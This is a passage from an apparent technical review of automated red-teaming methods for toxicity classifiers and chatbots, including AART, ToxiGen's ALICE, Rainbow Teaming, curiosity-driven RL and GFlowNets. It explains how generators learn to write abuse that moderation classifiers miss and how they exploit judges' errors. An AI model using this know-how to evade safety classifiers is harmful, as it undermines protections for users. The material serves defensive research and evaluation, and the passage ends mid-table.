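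A favourable draw would not be unusual. The published list has 26 names, and 13 describe prejudice against a group of people, such as racism, sexism and ageism. Five random names would include two or three of these on average. The held-out type, "identity attack", is therefore on the list many times, though never under that name. The experiment shows that a model's general knowledge can supply a harm type missing from the seeds, but it gives little evidence about types that are also missing from the model's list. That list begins with "threat" but has no name that covers sexually explicit comments, although both are CivilComments harm types.

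If PaLM 2 had followed every name, about half of the Constitutional 25 outputs would have been identity attacks. The judge labeled only a fifth of them that way, and some of those labels may be wrong. Its accuracy on identity attacks was 84%, and it also labeled 10% to 16% of the outputs from programs that only edit words as identity attacks. In-Seed's 13.4% is within that range, so it may reflect only the judge's errors.

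As a rough estimate, if the judge is right 84% of the time both on identity attacks and on other comments, the earlier correction for judge error lowers Constitutional 5 from 26% to about 15% and Constitutional 25 from 19.8% to about 6%. In-Seed falls slightly below zero, which is impossible, so the assumed error rate may be too high for these texts. All these figures include texts that Perspective caught. Only 5% of the Constitutional 5 outputs both reached the held-out type and got past Perspective.

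### Names too close to the seed, and names too far from it

Discover-Adapt sometimes paraphrases the seed without adding a new harm type. In the comment about locking up Maryland, for example, the model changed only the swear word. It had been given the harm type "angry", and the comment was already angry, so almost any rewrite would have fitted. This failure is most likely when the seed already contains what the harm type describes, which is more likely with In-Seed because it takes all its harm types from the seed.

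The other failure occurs when the name has little to do with the seed. One seed called a man named Carl a one-hit wonder and insulted his politics. The name was "spamming", so a faithful example would have had nothing to do with Carl. PaLM 2 instead wrote that Carl was deranged and had mental issues. The new comment moves away from the seed by dropping the one-hit wonder jibe, but it contains no spam. Lal and colleagues report that failing to follow the requested type was the most common error, and was worse when the type was very different from the seed. They add that human attackers also find such changes difficult.

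A failed adaptation can still count as diverse. For example, a judge might see the remark about Carl's mental health as an attack on people with mental illness, and therefore as an identity attack, even though none was requested.

The successful example paired "misogyny" with the seed about preferring Hitler. That seed already mocked someone's political views, and the model could extend the mockery to views about women. A program could look for similar pairings by skipping harm types that already describe the seed and those with no plausible connection to it. It could also work without a seed.

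### AART: people write the recipe

*AART* (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that needs no seeds. The method tests applications that generate text, so it produces requests that a chatbot should refuse. The same procedure could produce abusive comments instead.

People first decide what the test should vary, such as the harmful activity, the region and the format of the text. They write a prompt, or "recipe", for each of these, and a language model responds with a list. People then remove unsuitable entries and decide how many examples they want. The model combines entries from the lists into requests and explains how each request fits its entries. The explanations come with labels for region and format, so the team can check coverage without paying annotators. Another team can reuse the recipes with a different policy or different regions.

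In a demonstration, the researchers imagined a writing tool with users around the world. Their recipes asked for 100 crimes or dangerous activities, 100 kinds of text and the United Nations' list of regions. The program ran twice for each activity, with three kinds of text and three regions chosen at random each time, and produced 3,269 requests. The researchers left the lists unedited to show what the model could do alone. The published list of activities has about 70 entries, including both "kidnapping" and "kidnappings", as well as "circuses" and "landfills".

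To measure coverage, they searched the requests for words from the lists and found an activity in 38% of requests, a region in 41% and a format in 15%. An older automated method, adapted to the same task, reached 21%, 0% and 1%, and none of four existing datasets scored much above 10% on any of the three. This comparison favours AART, because the search terms came from its own lists and the four datasets had other purposes.

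Keyword searches also miss a lot, such as a request that covers southern Europe by mentioning Rome. When the researchers read 120 requests, they found the intended activity in 99%, the region in 97% and a sensible format in 85%. They considered 92.5% of the requests useful for testing. But coverage was uneven. Five regions accounted for 53% of the regions mentioned, and 13 formats appeared in only one request each.

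AART varies only what its users include in the recipe. Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss new attack patterns, and they expect people to look for rare problems while the program covers common ones.

### ToxiGen: researchers supply the groups

For *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) chose 13 minority groups, then used GPT-3 to write implicit hate about each, meaning hostile statements without slurs or swear words. They collected example sentences for every group, taking the toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit. They showed GPT-3 several examples at a time, read what it wrote and added the best results to the collection. They did the same with harmless sentences about each group, so that a classifier trained on the data would not learn to treat the group's name as a sign of abuse. The dataset has 274,186 statements, and 98.2% contain no profanity or slurs.

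GPT-3 wrote most of these by simply continuing the examples. For 14,174 of them, the researchers used ALICE, a procedure that brings a toxicity classifier into the writing. ALICE scores each possible next word w as

score(w) = 0.5 × log p_LM(w) + 0.5 × log p_CLF(w)

p_LM(w) is the probability that the language model assigns to w. When the aim is an attack, p_CLF(w) is the probability that the classifier assigns to "harmless" for the text so far with w added. Words therefore score high when they are fluent and make the text look harmless. ALICE keeps the ten best partial sentences at each step and extends them. With harmless examples, it can instead look for harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags.

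The researchers compared the two ways of writing on 125 prompts, about half of them toxic. HateBERT, the classifier that guided ALICE, misjudged 33 of ALICE's 125 statements (26.4%) and 21 of the 125 ordinary ones (16.8%). These totals include false alarms as well as missed abuse. ALICE also lost much of the toxicity, as guided word edits do. With toxic prompts, human annotators considered 67.7% of the ordinary statements toxic, but only 40.3% of ALICE's.

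The statements were still useful for training. Fine-tuning HateBERT on ToxiGen raised its AUC (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) by 0.07 to 0.19 on three sets of human-written text.

ToxiGen varies the target of the abuse but not the harm type. Nearly all its toxic statements are identity attacks, so counting CivilComments harm types would barely reflect its coverage of 13 groups. It is not designed to produce threats or obscenity, and it leaves out groups that Hartvigsen and colleagues regard as historically dominant. They also suggest adding combinations of groups later.

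Researchers still use the dataset. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of moderation on the streaming site Twitch, took 20,000 hateful statements from it, but only those that a RoBERTa classifier had scored between 0.8 and 1. This filter removes mislabelled harmless statements, but it also removes toxic statements that the classifier scored below 0.8, which may be the most useful for finding attacks.

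Later datasets use longer lists or combine them with other lists. *HateBench* (2025) combined 34 identity groups with six prompts and six language models, and its researchers labelled all 11,016 resulting texts by hand. *ToxSyn-PT* (Brito, Dollis and colleagues, 2025) combined nine groups with 12 kinds of toxic argument, such as playing down a group's real problems, and later added two more. These kinds of argument are similar to tactics. The team wrote examples about only two groups, Black people and women, and used GPT-4o Mini to extend them to the other groups in Portuguese. When annotators labelled 5,208 of the texts without seeing the intended labels, they disagreed with about 6% of the toxicity labels and fewer than 1% of the target groups. A model can therefore adapt examples about one group to another, provided that someone names the second group.

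### A grid of sixty cells

Crossing lists produces a grid, which shows where attacks are missing. Suppose a developer combines the five CivilComments harm types with four tactics (irony, false praise, rhetorical question and fictional frame) and three registers, or levels of formality (slang, everyday and formal). There are

5 × 4 × 3 = 60 cells

One cell is "threat, rhetorical question, everyday", and "Do you still take the same bus home?" could go in it.

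Counting harm types, tactics and registers separately can hide most of the gaps. Five texts can include every harm type, tactic and register at least once while leaving 55 of the 60 cells empty. Twenty well-chosen texts can include every pair, such as every harm type with every tactic, and still leave 40 empty.

Choosing cells at random is also inefficient. Sixty random requests would leave about 22 of the 60 cells empty, and reaching every cell would take about 281 requests on average. A program should instead go through the cells in order, asking for perhaps ten drafts in each, or 600 in total.

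A generator may not produce the harm type it was asked for, so the plan for a dataset can give a misleading picture of its contents. *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes how Google used the AART procedure to produce training data for its guard model. The team chose four harm types and had Gemini list topics and uses, then generated 100,000 examples spread evenly across them. In the final test set, human raters labelled 895 examples as hate speech, 383 as dangerous content, 360 as sexual content and 239 as harassment. Part of the imbalance may come from later steps, because the team added other data and selected many examples that a model was unsure about.

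The developer should therefore have a judge place each draft in a cell without seeing the request. Three counts per cell are enough to find out why a cell has no attacks. The numbers below are invented.

| Cell | Drafts requested | Toxic drafts that fit the cell | Missed by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, irony, everyday | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Obscene, fictional frame, slang | 10 | 8 | 0 |
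| Threat, false praise, formal | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Sexually explicit, rhetorical question, formal | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Only the ironic insults produced attacks. The classifier caught all eight obscene texts, so it may detect obscenity well, although a classifier that missed one such text in five would still catch eight in a row about one time in six. For formal threats, the problem is the generator, which wrote only one in ten attempts. The judge's labels for the other nine texts would show whether they had turned into insults or lost their toxicity.

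The sexually explicit cell is harder to interpret. The model may have refused to write such texts, the judge may not recognise them, or the combination may hardly exist. Asking a person to write two or three examples is a quick way to find out. If the person succeeds, the examples can go into the generator's prompt, and if the judge rejects them, the judge should be checked.

Assuming that an empty cell resembles its neighbours is risky. Furniturewala and Zubiaga found that classifiers' vulnerability to their attacks varied substantially across target groups, 20 in the Jigsaw data and 13 in ToxiGen. But adding ToxiGen's 13 groups to the grid would raise it from 60 cells to 780, and ten drafts in each would mean 7,800 texts to judge. A developer who cannot judge that many could cover every pair first and then add drafts around the cells where the classifier fails. Rainbow Teaming also uses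 a grid but fills the cells by search.

### Harms that the generator has not read about

Empty cells in a grid reveal gaps only among the harm types already listed. Asking a language model to name more types may not help, because it learned the names from existing text, which won't include a coded insult invented on a forum last week. The model can combine familiar elements in new ways, but every name on PaLM 2's list was an established term.

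Recent systems have automated other parts of the work. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) has an agent that reads new research and adds the attack methods it finds, but its 314 risk categories come from an existing taxonomy. In *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), a paper on image moderation, a model generates topics and subtopics, along with target groups, contexts and regional aspects, but the topics come from harm policies that people have already chosen.

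*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study, found that practitioners who reused a dataset often inherited its categories of harm and rarely asked whether those categories were complete.

However, an attack only has to be new to the classifier, and a generator may be able to write many kinds of harm that the classifier's training data lacked. In a study by Brito and colleagues, GPT-4o Mini easily wrote the kind of hate that classifiers mostly missed. They trained one classifier on ToLD-BR, a set of Portuguese tweets with fewer than 30 examples for each minority group it labels, and it recognised only 10 of the 2,472 toxic texts in their test set. The best of three classifiers trained on social media caught 20%.

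The classifiers may have struggled with the style of the generated texts as well as the harm type. The tweets were informal and often openly abusive, while the machine-generated texts were more indirect. A classifier trained on the generated texts also transferred poorly, catching only 17% of the toxic texts in ToLD-BR compared with 94% in its own test set.

A classifier can also recognise a harm that its training data did not include. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) kept four risk topics out of a guard model's training, then tested the model on them. It did about as well as with full training on three of the topics, but its accuracy fell to 62.2% on the fourth, copyright violations. A developer therefore has to test each harm type the generator can name to find out which ones the classifier misses.

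Recognising that a text is harmful is easier than recognising that it belongs to a new category. *ProGuard* (2025) randomly removed half the categories from several lists and asked guard models whether unsafe content fit any of the remaining ones. Most models struggled, though a model trained for the task did better. An automated judge may have the same difficulty with the "other" category when counting harm types.

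Reports from people can reveal harms that existing lists miss. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) studied such reports, although they looked at harm from AI systems rather than abusive comments. They used a language model to find 575,000 posts about harm from AI among 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The model summarised each post, extracted topics from the summaries and merged them step by step into 12 categories with 47 subdivisions, without starting from an existing list. These categories covered the risks that experts had already described, more specific ones that their lists had overlooked, such as different forms of privacy violation, and growing concerns such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion.

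The language model in this study only had to recognise and group harms that people had described, which is easier than thinking of them unprompted. A forum could use a model to group the harms described in users' complaints, appeals against moderation and moderators' notes. These records would also show how often each kind of abuse occurs, which a list generated by a model does not.

Such reports also have gaps. Rowe and colleagues point out that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. People who leave a forum because of abuse may never report it. In a check of 100 posts, 30% of those the model had selected were not about harm from AI. Reports of actual abuse arrive only after someone has suffered it.

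Specialists can sometimes anticipate new types of harm. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes how Microsoft's red team defines new categories of harm when a model gains new abilities, because existing benchmarks measure only harms that people already had in mind. When chatbots became more persuasive, for example, the team considered how someone could use them maliciously and built a test. Discover-Adapt can take the names of harm types from a fixed list, so a developer can add a category suggested by a specialist or a user's report and generate attacks from it without retraining the generator.

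## Search and reinforcement learning that reward variety

Discover-Adapt does not learn from its results, so when one rewrite gets past the classifier, the next is no more likely to do so. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a generator on its results. The generator writes a batch of texts, a program gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes texts with high rewards more likely. Success rates can rise steeply, but the output often narrows to a few patterns, a problem researchers call mode collapse or diversity collapse.

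Most systems that try to generate varied attacks target a chatbot rather than a toxicity classifier. The generator writes a prompt, the chatbot replies, and a safety classifier or a language model scores the reply. An attack here is a prompt that draws a harmful reply. A developer can use the same methods to attack a toxicity classifier, but only with a different reward.

### Why success leads to repetition

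Suppose a generator knows two attacks that always work. It writes attack A 6% of the time and attack B 2% of the time, and everything else it writes fails. A success has a reward of 1 and a failure has a reward of 0. In the simplest form of RL, training changes the generator's internal score for text i at a rate proportional to

πᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄)

where πᵢ is the text's current probability, rᵢ is its reward and r̄ is the average reward. A and B have the same reward, but A's score rises three times as fast because the generator writes it three times as often. By the time 90% of the texts succeed, the generator writes A 86% of the time and B only 4%. At 99% success, B's share is 1.5%, lower than before training, although B works as well as A.

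If attacks A and B start out equally common, one can become more common by chance, because training uses samples and reinforces whichever attack appears more often in the first few batches. Once every text succeeds, every reward equals the average, so learning stops and the lost attack does not return.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, distinguish this effect from a second one, which is that a generator has no incentive to find new attacks when an old one earns the same reward. Even if its output keeps some randomness, it can keep choosing among the same few attacks.

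### A bonus for novelty

Hong and colleagues added a reward for texts that differ from everything the generator has already written. For a prompt x that draws a reply y, training maximises the average of

R(y) − β D_KL(π‖π_ref) − λ_E log π(x) + λ₁B₁(x) + λ₂B₂(x)

R(y) is the judge's toxicity score for the reply. The next term penalises the generator π more the further it moves from the original language model π_ref, which discourages gibberish. The third term, an entropy bonus, favours texts to which the generator assigns low probability. The novelty rewards are B₁, the negative of the text's Self-BLEU overlap with all earlier texts, and B₂, the negative sum of its embedding similarities to them. The weights β and λ set the importance of each term.

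A novelty reward falls as the generator repeats itself. Suppose it has written 90 insults with a similarity of 0.8 to one another, and a threat would have a similarity of 0.3 to each. If we average the similarities instead of summing them, to keep the numbers small, another insult gets a novelty reward of −0.8 and a threat gets −0.3. Once the generator has also written 90 threats that are as similar to one another as the insults are, both kinds get −0.55.

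The first experiment used GPT-2 as both the generator and the target. The generator added a few words to unfinished film reviews to try to make the target continue them with toxic text. Curiosity-driven training produced about as many toxic replies as ordinary RL, but with much more varied prompts. Against two models trained to follow instructions, it also produced more toxic replies than the other methods, perhaps because a generator that keeps exploring finds attacks the others miss.

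Simpler changes worked less well than the curiosity method. A larger β kept the texts varied but reduced their success, because the generator stayed close to a model that was bad at attacking. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes word choice more random, increased variety but left it well below the curiosity method's. The entropy bonus alone, which rewards randomness but doesn't track what the generator has already tried, had little effect on embedding diversity and none on Self-BLEU.

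The method found 196 prompts that led Llama-2-7B-chat, a model trained to avoid toxic replies, to give replies that the judge rated toxic. Some of these ratings may be wrong. In one published example, the chatbot politely explains that a language model cannot become a doctor, and the judge gives this reply a 94% probability of being toxic. The other three examples in the table are confused, but none is clearly abusive.

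Kwon and colleagues found much less benefit when they compared two generators trained with PPO, a standard RL algorithm. The one with an ordinary reward, the extreme case mentioned earlier, produced only three unique attacks, with a success rate of 92%. The one with a novelty reward produced four, with a success rate of 37%. Their models, judges and sampling differed from those in the original study. Hong and colleagues evaluated every text written during training, while Kwon and colleagues drew a sample from each generator. A generator that moves from one kind of attack to the next can build a varied collection over a training run while writing only one kind at a time. A developer who uses a novelty reward should therefore save attacks throughout training.

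*DiveR-CT* (2024), which describes a later RL method, reports that rewards based on past texts encourage diversity at first but become less effective as training continues. This may be because new texts make up a smaller share of the history as it grows. After 10,000 texts, another 100 insults add only 1%, so they barely change the reward for writing the next insult.

### An archive with one attack per cell

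*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) adapts MAP-Elites, an evolutionary search algorithm from the quality-diversity family. It stores attacks in a grid and keeps only the best one in each cell, which prevents one successful attack from crowding out the rest. A language model rewrites stored attacks on instruction, with no further training.

Their grid crosses ten categories of risk with ten styles of attack, which gives 100 cells. Each round has five steps:

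1. The program picks a stored prompt at random and chooses a different cell as its destination. It favours destinations where the current prompt is weak.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the destination's risk category, then rewrites the result to fit its style.
3. The program discards the new prompt if its wording is too close to the original.
4. The target chatbot answers the new prompt.
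5. Another language model compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the destination cell. It does so several times, in both orders, and the prompt that wins the majority keeps the cell.

Samvelyan and colleagues compared answers instead of scoring them for two reasons. Language models agree with people more often on comparisons than on single grades. A score also has a maximum, and once a prompt reaches it, the program cannot rank a better one above it.

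After 2,000 rounds, or about 20 attempts per cell, GPT-4 judged that about 92% of the stored prompts worked against Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and that 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The researchers checked GPT-4's labels against human labels on 100 prompts and replies. GPT-4 agreed with people on 81% of them, while people agreed with one another on 83%.

Moving attacks between cells was important. The method did worse when the language model wrote each prompt from scratch or rewrote prompts only within their own cells. Apparently, a tactic that works for one risk category can be a starting point for another. If toxicity classifiers behave the same way, a disguise that hides insults may need only small changes to hide threats.

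Rainbow Teaming never checks that a new prompt belongs in its destination cell, so a full grid does not prove that the attacks cover every category. Samvelyan and colleagues left out this check because a classifier could mislabel the prompt. In Lal and colleagues' experiments, however, PaLM 2 often failed to write the type of harm it was asked for, so a cell for threats could easily contain an insult. One of Rainbow Teaming's two success measures partly corrects for this, because Llama Guard counts a prompt as successful only if the reply violates the risk category of the prompt's cell.

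The grid also limits what the method can find. People choose its categories, as in AART, and each cell keeps only one attack, even when many different ones would fit. A single run therefore produces 100 prompts, and Kwon and colleagues had to combine several runs to collect 1,024.

### Goals first, then different attempts

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) split the task into two steps. They first have a language model write a long list of goals, then use reinforcement learning to train a generator to achieve them. The goals do not have to work as attacks, so an ordinary model can supply them. In one published prompt, they give the model two examples and ask for 200 more. They also had a language model extract goals from an existing collection of prompts written by human red teamers.

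Each goal consists of an instruction and a criterion. The generator receives the instruction with an example, and another language model uses the criterion to answer a yes-or-no question about the chatbot's reply. The probability it gives to "yes" becomes the reward. For unsafe content, Beutel and colleagues averaged this with a score from OpenAI's moderation service:

R = 0.5 × P(the reply meets the criterion) + 0.5 × (moderation score)

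If the moderation score were the only reward, the generator could ignore its instructions and repeat one prompt that reliably drew an unsafe reply, earning the full reward for every goal. The criterion halves that reward when the reply is unrelated to the goal, but the generator still has some incentive to repeat itself. A further reward for staying close to the example helps, because the examples differ from goal to goal.

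Separate goals vary the kind of harm, but Beutel and colleagues noticed that the generator still relied on a few tactics, so they had it make several attempts at each goal. Each new attempt is conditioned on the earlier ones and earns a higher reward if it succeeds and differs from them. The measure of difference focuses on style and tactics because the generator could otherwise earn the reward by changing the subject.

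Hong and colleagues' generator isn't given its past texts as input. They affect only its reward, so it needs further training before it writes something new. A generator that is given its earlier attempts can learn the more general skill of writing an attack that is not on a given list, and can keep using it after training ends. Beutel and colleagues report effective attacks that were considerably more diverse than those of earlier general methods. They tested both unsafe requests and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document or web page that a chatbot reads.

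### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, does not try to maximise the reward. It tries to write each text y with a probability proportional to its reward:

π(y) = R(y) / Z

Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible texts. If only three texts had nonzero rewards, of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.45, the generator should write them 40%, 40% and 20% of the time. A generator that maximised the average reward could write the first one every time.

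Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible texts, so the usual training method learns an estimate of Z along with the generator. It minimises

(log Z + log π(y) − log R(y))²

A poor estimate makes training unstable and can itself cause collapse. Kwon and colleagues' Stable-GFlowNet avoids the estimate by comparing two texts:

[log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) − log(R(y₁)/R(y₂))]²

Z is the same for both texts, so it cancels out. Attacks A and B from the earlier example have equal rewards, but A is three times as likely, which gives a loss of (ln 3)², or about 1.2. Training reduces this loss by making B more common relative to A, while training on success alone does the opposite.

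The rewards are noisy because a chatbot can give different replies to the same prompt. Kwon and colleagues therefore ignore pairs whose rewards differ too little, for example by less than a factor of about 1.6. This rule excludes the pair A and B, but training can still compare each of them with a third text. If the third text has a reward of only 0.1, training makes A and B each ten times as likely as that text, and so equally likely.

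In an ablation test, the standard GFlowNet found 67 unique attacks. Comparing pairs raised this to 108, and also ignoring noisy pairs raised it to 121. Replacing the normalizing constant Z with the mean or median of each batch gave 106 and 110 attacks, respectively, so the first gain did not depend on comparing pairs. The main benefit of the pairs is that they make it possible to filter out noise.

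Sampling in proportion to reward has two limits. First, a GFlowNet learns only from texts it has written or stored, so attacks missing from those texts cannot correct its probabilities. *DiveR-CT* describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem, since the method has no incentive to look for new groups of attacks. Second, the method preserves variety among individual texts but does not balance types of harm. Suppose 1,000 insults and ten threats all have the same reward. A perfect GFlowNet writes each of the 1,010 texts equally often, so 99% of its output is insults. A developer who wants more threats has to build harm type into the reward.

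### How much variety RL removes

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) tracked diversity collapse during training, aiming to reproduce a narrowing that Bullwinkel and colleagues had reported earlier that year. The generator, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, attacked a small chatbot that was also learning to refuse. The generator received a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure, with no reward for variety. In each of three runs, the generator was updated 24 times and the chatbot 12 times.

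The training method was group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares the 16 attacks the generator writes for each request. If four succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each failure −0.6. Training makes texts with a positive advantage more likely. If all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero, even if they are nearly identical.

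Tava's measure, Attack Diversity Retention (ADR), is the share of the untrained generator's variety that remains. For each of 26 test requests, the generator writes eight attacks. Let d_b(u) be the mean embedding distance between all pairs of valid attacks on request b after u updates. Then

ADR(u) = Σ_b d_b(u) / Σ_b d_b(0)

If two requests had mean distances of 0.20 and 0.30 before training and 0.10 and 0.25 after it, ADR would be 0.35/0.50, or 0.70. Before training, Tava decided to count a run as less diverse only if ADR and its whole 95% interval were below 0.75 and the attacks were still effective.

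| After 12 rounds | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR (95% interval) | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) |
| Length-matched ADR (95% interval) | 0.71 (0.61–0.84) | 0.68 (0.54–0.751) | 0.72 (0.65–0.80) |
| First-try success, before and after | 0.04, 0.85 | 0.00, 0.58 | 0.00, 0.77 |
| Average length relative to the start | 1.89 | 1.16 | 2.07 |
| Successes using a hypothetical frame | 79% | 63% | 32% |

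All three runs met the criterion. They lost between 37% and 39% of their original spread, while first-try success rose from at most 0.04 to between 0.58 and 0.85. The share of pairs that were near-duplicates (similarity above 0.95) rose from less than 5% to between 13% and 21%.

Diversity fell unevenly. In two runs it first rose well above its starting level, to 1.41 and 1.66, and none of the runs met the criterion after four or eight rounds. Run 1 recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates before falling again. A developer who checked only once could easily misjudge the trend.

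Part of the measured loss comes from length. The attacks grew longer during training, and longer texts tended to have more similar embeddings even before training. Tava later added a comparison to the original design that used only pairs of similar length, and the loss shrank to about 30%. All three intervals then extended above 0.75, so none of the runs would have met the criterion, although all three intervals were still below 1. Some effect of length may remain, because nearly all the late attacks in runs 1 and 3 fell into the longest group, which has no upper limit.

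Tava ended training early, partly for budget reasons, after seeing that the intervals for all three runs had fallen below 0.75. Because the scores were still moving up and down, stopping then probably makes the loss look more certain than it was. Tava therefore treats the intervals as descriptive. The paper also has no comparison run with a fixed chatbot or a reward for variety, so it cannot show what caused the narrowing or how to prevent it.

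The tactics changed too. An automatic labeller assigned successful attacks to families, one of which presents the request as fiction or a hypothetical case. Pooled over the runs, this family rose from 14% of the 541 successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. Its share before training was 0%, but of only 20 successes. A sample that small would miss a tactic with a true share of 14% about one time in twenty, so 14% is the safer baseline.

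ADR hardly reflects this change. Run 1 used hypothetical frames in 79% of its successful attacks and run 3 in 32%, yet both had the same ADR. Two generators can lose the same amount of embedding spread even if one relies on a single tactic and the other uses several. ADR also compares only attacks for the same request, and Tava supplied the requests, so ADR cannot show whether a generator that chose its own targets would stop attempting some kinds of harm.

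### A diversity reward with mixed results

Another 2026 experiment compared results with and without a reward for variety. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) wanted a generator that could produce attacks for any goal described in words, including goals absent from its training. Like Beutel and colleagues, they put much of the variety into the instructions. For each goal, they asked a large language model for 100 specific examples and 20 ways to disguise a request, enough for 2,000 combinations. The language model also wrote a list of questions to help a judge decide whether an attack had worked.

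Training Qwen3-8B on these instructions raised its average success on familiar goals from 34% to 85%. On unfamiliar goals, this model's average success rose from 21% to 29%, and a version trained against a different chatbot reached 38%. The untrained model's successful attacks were still slightly more diverse on average, but among the trained models, the more successful ones also produced more diverse attacks. Higher success therefore does not always mean less variety, at least when the instructions are varied.

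Padmakumar and colleagues collected attacks from the untrained model, then trained it with a diversity reward that gave new attacks a higher reward the less they resembled this collection. In one configuration, the diversity reward slightly lowered success on familiar goals but raised it on unfamiliar ones, and the successful attacks were more diverse than the untrained model's. But when the researchers read the attacks, they could not identify any new features.

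They then added the same reward to the configuration that had worked best without it, and training collapsed, with very low success even on familiar goals. They could not explain this and did not have the computing power to try other settings. The two parts of the reward had equal weight, so it may have been easier for the generator to earn reward by being different than by succeeding. The collection of old attacks also stayed fixed, so a generator could produce one attack unlike those in the collection and repeat it without losing any of the reward. Each result comes from a single run, so luck may account for some of the difference.

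### When the classifier is the target

When the target is a toxicity classifier, there is no chatbot, and the classifier scores the generator's text directly. An obvious reward is 1 − s(u), where s(u) is the toxicity score of text u, but a generator can get nearly the full reward by writing harmless text such as thank-you notes. ALICE, the procedure that used a classifier to guide some of ToxiGen's writing, had a milder form of this problem. Its statements were less often toxic than those generated without it.

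Rewarding variety does not stop the generator from writing harmless text. With a novelty bonus, it would write many different thank-you notes. An archive would fill its cells with them, and a GFlowNet would write them far more often than real attacks because there are so many more of them. The reward needs a separate judge that gives the probability J(u) that text u is toxic.

How the program combines the two scores also matters. The numbers below are invented, apart from the classifier scores that the earlier examples used.

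| Text | Classifier's score s | Judge's score J | Average of (1 − s) and J | Product of (1 − s) and J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thank you for sharing this" | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| "Only a fool would write this" | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| "Only someone of your rare gifts would write this" | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

If the reward is the average of the two scores, a harmless text gets more than half the possible reward, about as much as a plain insult that the classifier catches. Multiplying the scores instead means a text must do well on both. Any novelty bonus should also depend on the text doing well on both. Hong and colleagues' formula adds the bonus to the other terms, so an unusual text gets it even if the attack fails.

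Even the product can reward gibberish. Kwon and colleagues note that toxicity classifiers often give gibberish scores of 0.2 to 0.3, apparently at random. If the target and the judge both give a string of gibberish 0.25, the product is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19, which is more than the plain insult gets. In their chatbot experiments, GFlowNets with no protection against gibberish found no successful attacks. Their solution is to cancel the reward when the least likely words or word fragments in a text (seven in the version they chose) are too improbable on average, as measured by a language model. A developer could also cancel the reward whenever J is below 0.5.

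The generator will also learn the judge's mistakes. It gets a high reward whenever the judge labels a text toxic and the target labels it harmless, and either label may be wrong. For example, Yue and Vance found that language models give too much weight to the word "you". A generator trained with such a judge might learn to write harmless remarks addressed to the reader, and retraining the classifier on them would teach it the same error. Padmakumar and colleagues saw more of this kind of exploitation when they trained a generator on one goal with one automatic detector than when they used many goals and varied questions.

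A second judge that plays no part in training can reveal the problem. Kwon and colleagues trained their generator with Llama Guard 3, then scored the results with ShieldGemma. Stable-GFlowNet's success rate was 93% with the first judge and 94% with the second. Rainbow Teaming's fell from 66% to 2%, although the 66% is the doubtful figure mentioned earlier. Agreement between two guard models is reassuring, but they may share blind spots.

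People have to check some of the texts as well. Each of Tava's runs produced 36,864 attacks during training, far too many to read, but annotators could read 200 of the rewarded texts every few updates. If the share they consider toxic falls while the reward keeps rising, the generator is probably exploiting the judge. The developer can then stop the run and go back to an earlier version of the generator.

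## Comparing methods on a harm type they have not seen

A method whose seeds include no threats has to generate them without examples. In 2024, Lal and colleagues built a test on this idea to compare word edits, language-model rewrites and Discover-Adapt as attacks on Perspective.

They held out one of the five CivilComments harm types at a time. When they held out threats, for example, they drew 25 toxic comments without the threat label, and each method produced new comments from those seeds. They then measured how many outputs got past Perspective, how many contained the held-out type, and how many did both.

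The researchers used PaLM 2, with its safety filters switched off, to generate the comments for Rewrite, Self-Refine and Discover-Adapt. They also used it to check each output for a harm type, with a yes-or-no question such as whether the comment contained a threat. The question did not define the harm type. Because the methods produced different numbers of outputs, the researchers drew ten samples of 50 outputs from each method and reported the mean and standard deviation.

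Lal and colleagues give a mild example of full success in their slides. The seed is "Stupid. What else is going to say? He is a crook." The new comment is "It's no surprise that a man would say something like that. They're all crooks." The new comment adds an identity attack by extending the insult to all men, and the classifier labels it non-toxic.

### The results

The main comparison covers one method of each kind.

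| Held-out type | Method | Got past Perspective | Had the held-out type | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity attack | WordNet | 6.0% ± 0.00 | 10.0% ± 0.00 | 0.0% ± 0.00 |
| | Polyjuice | 43.6% ± 2.15 | 7.4% ± 1.56 | 2.8% ± 1.33 |
| | Discover-Adapt | 21.6% ± 6.05 | 26.0% ± 4.73 | 5.0% ± 3.82 |
| Sexually explicit | WordNet | 20.0% ± 0.00 | 16.0% ± 0.00 | 0.0% ± 0.00 |
| | Polyjuice | 46.2% ± 3.85 | 8.1% ± 1.03 | 0.0% ± 0.00 |
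| | Discover-Adapt | 31.5% ± 1.86 | 14.1% ± 1.06 | 3.5% ± 1.86 |
| Insult | WordNet | 16.0% ± 0.00 | 24.0% ± 0.00 | 0.0% ± 0.00 |
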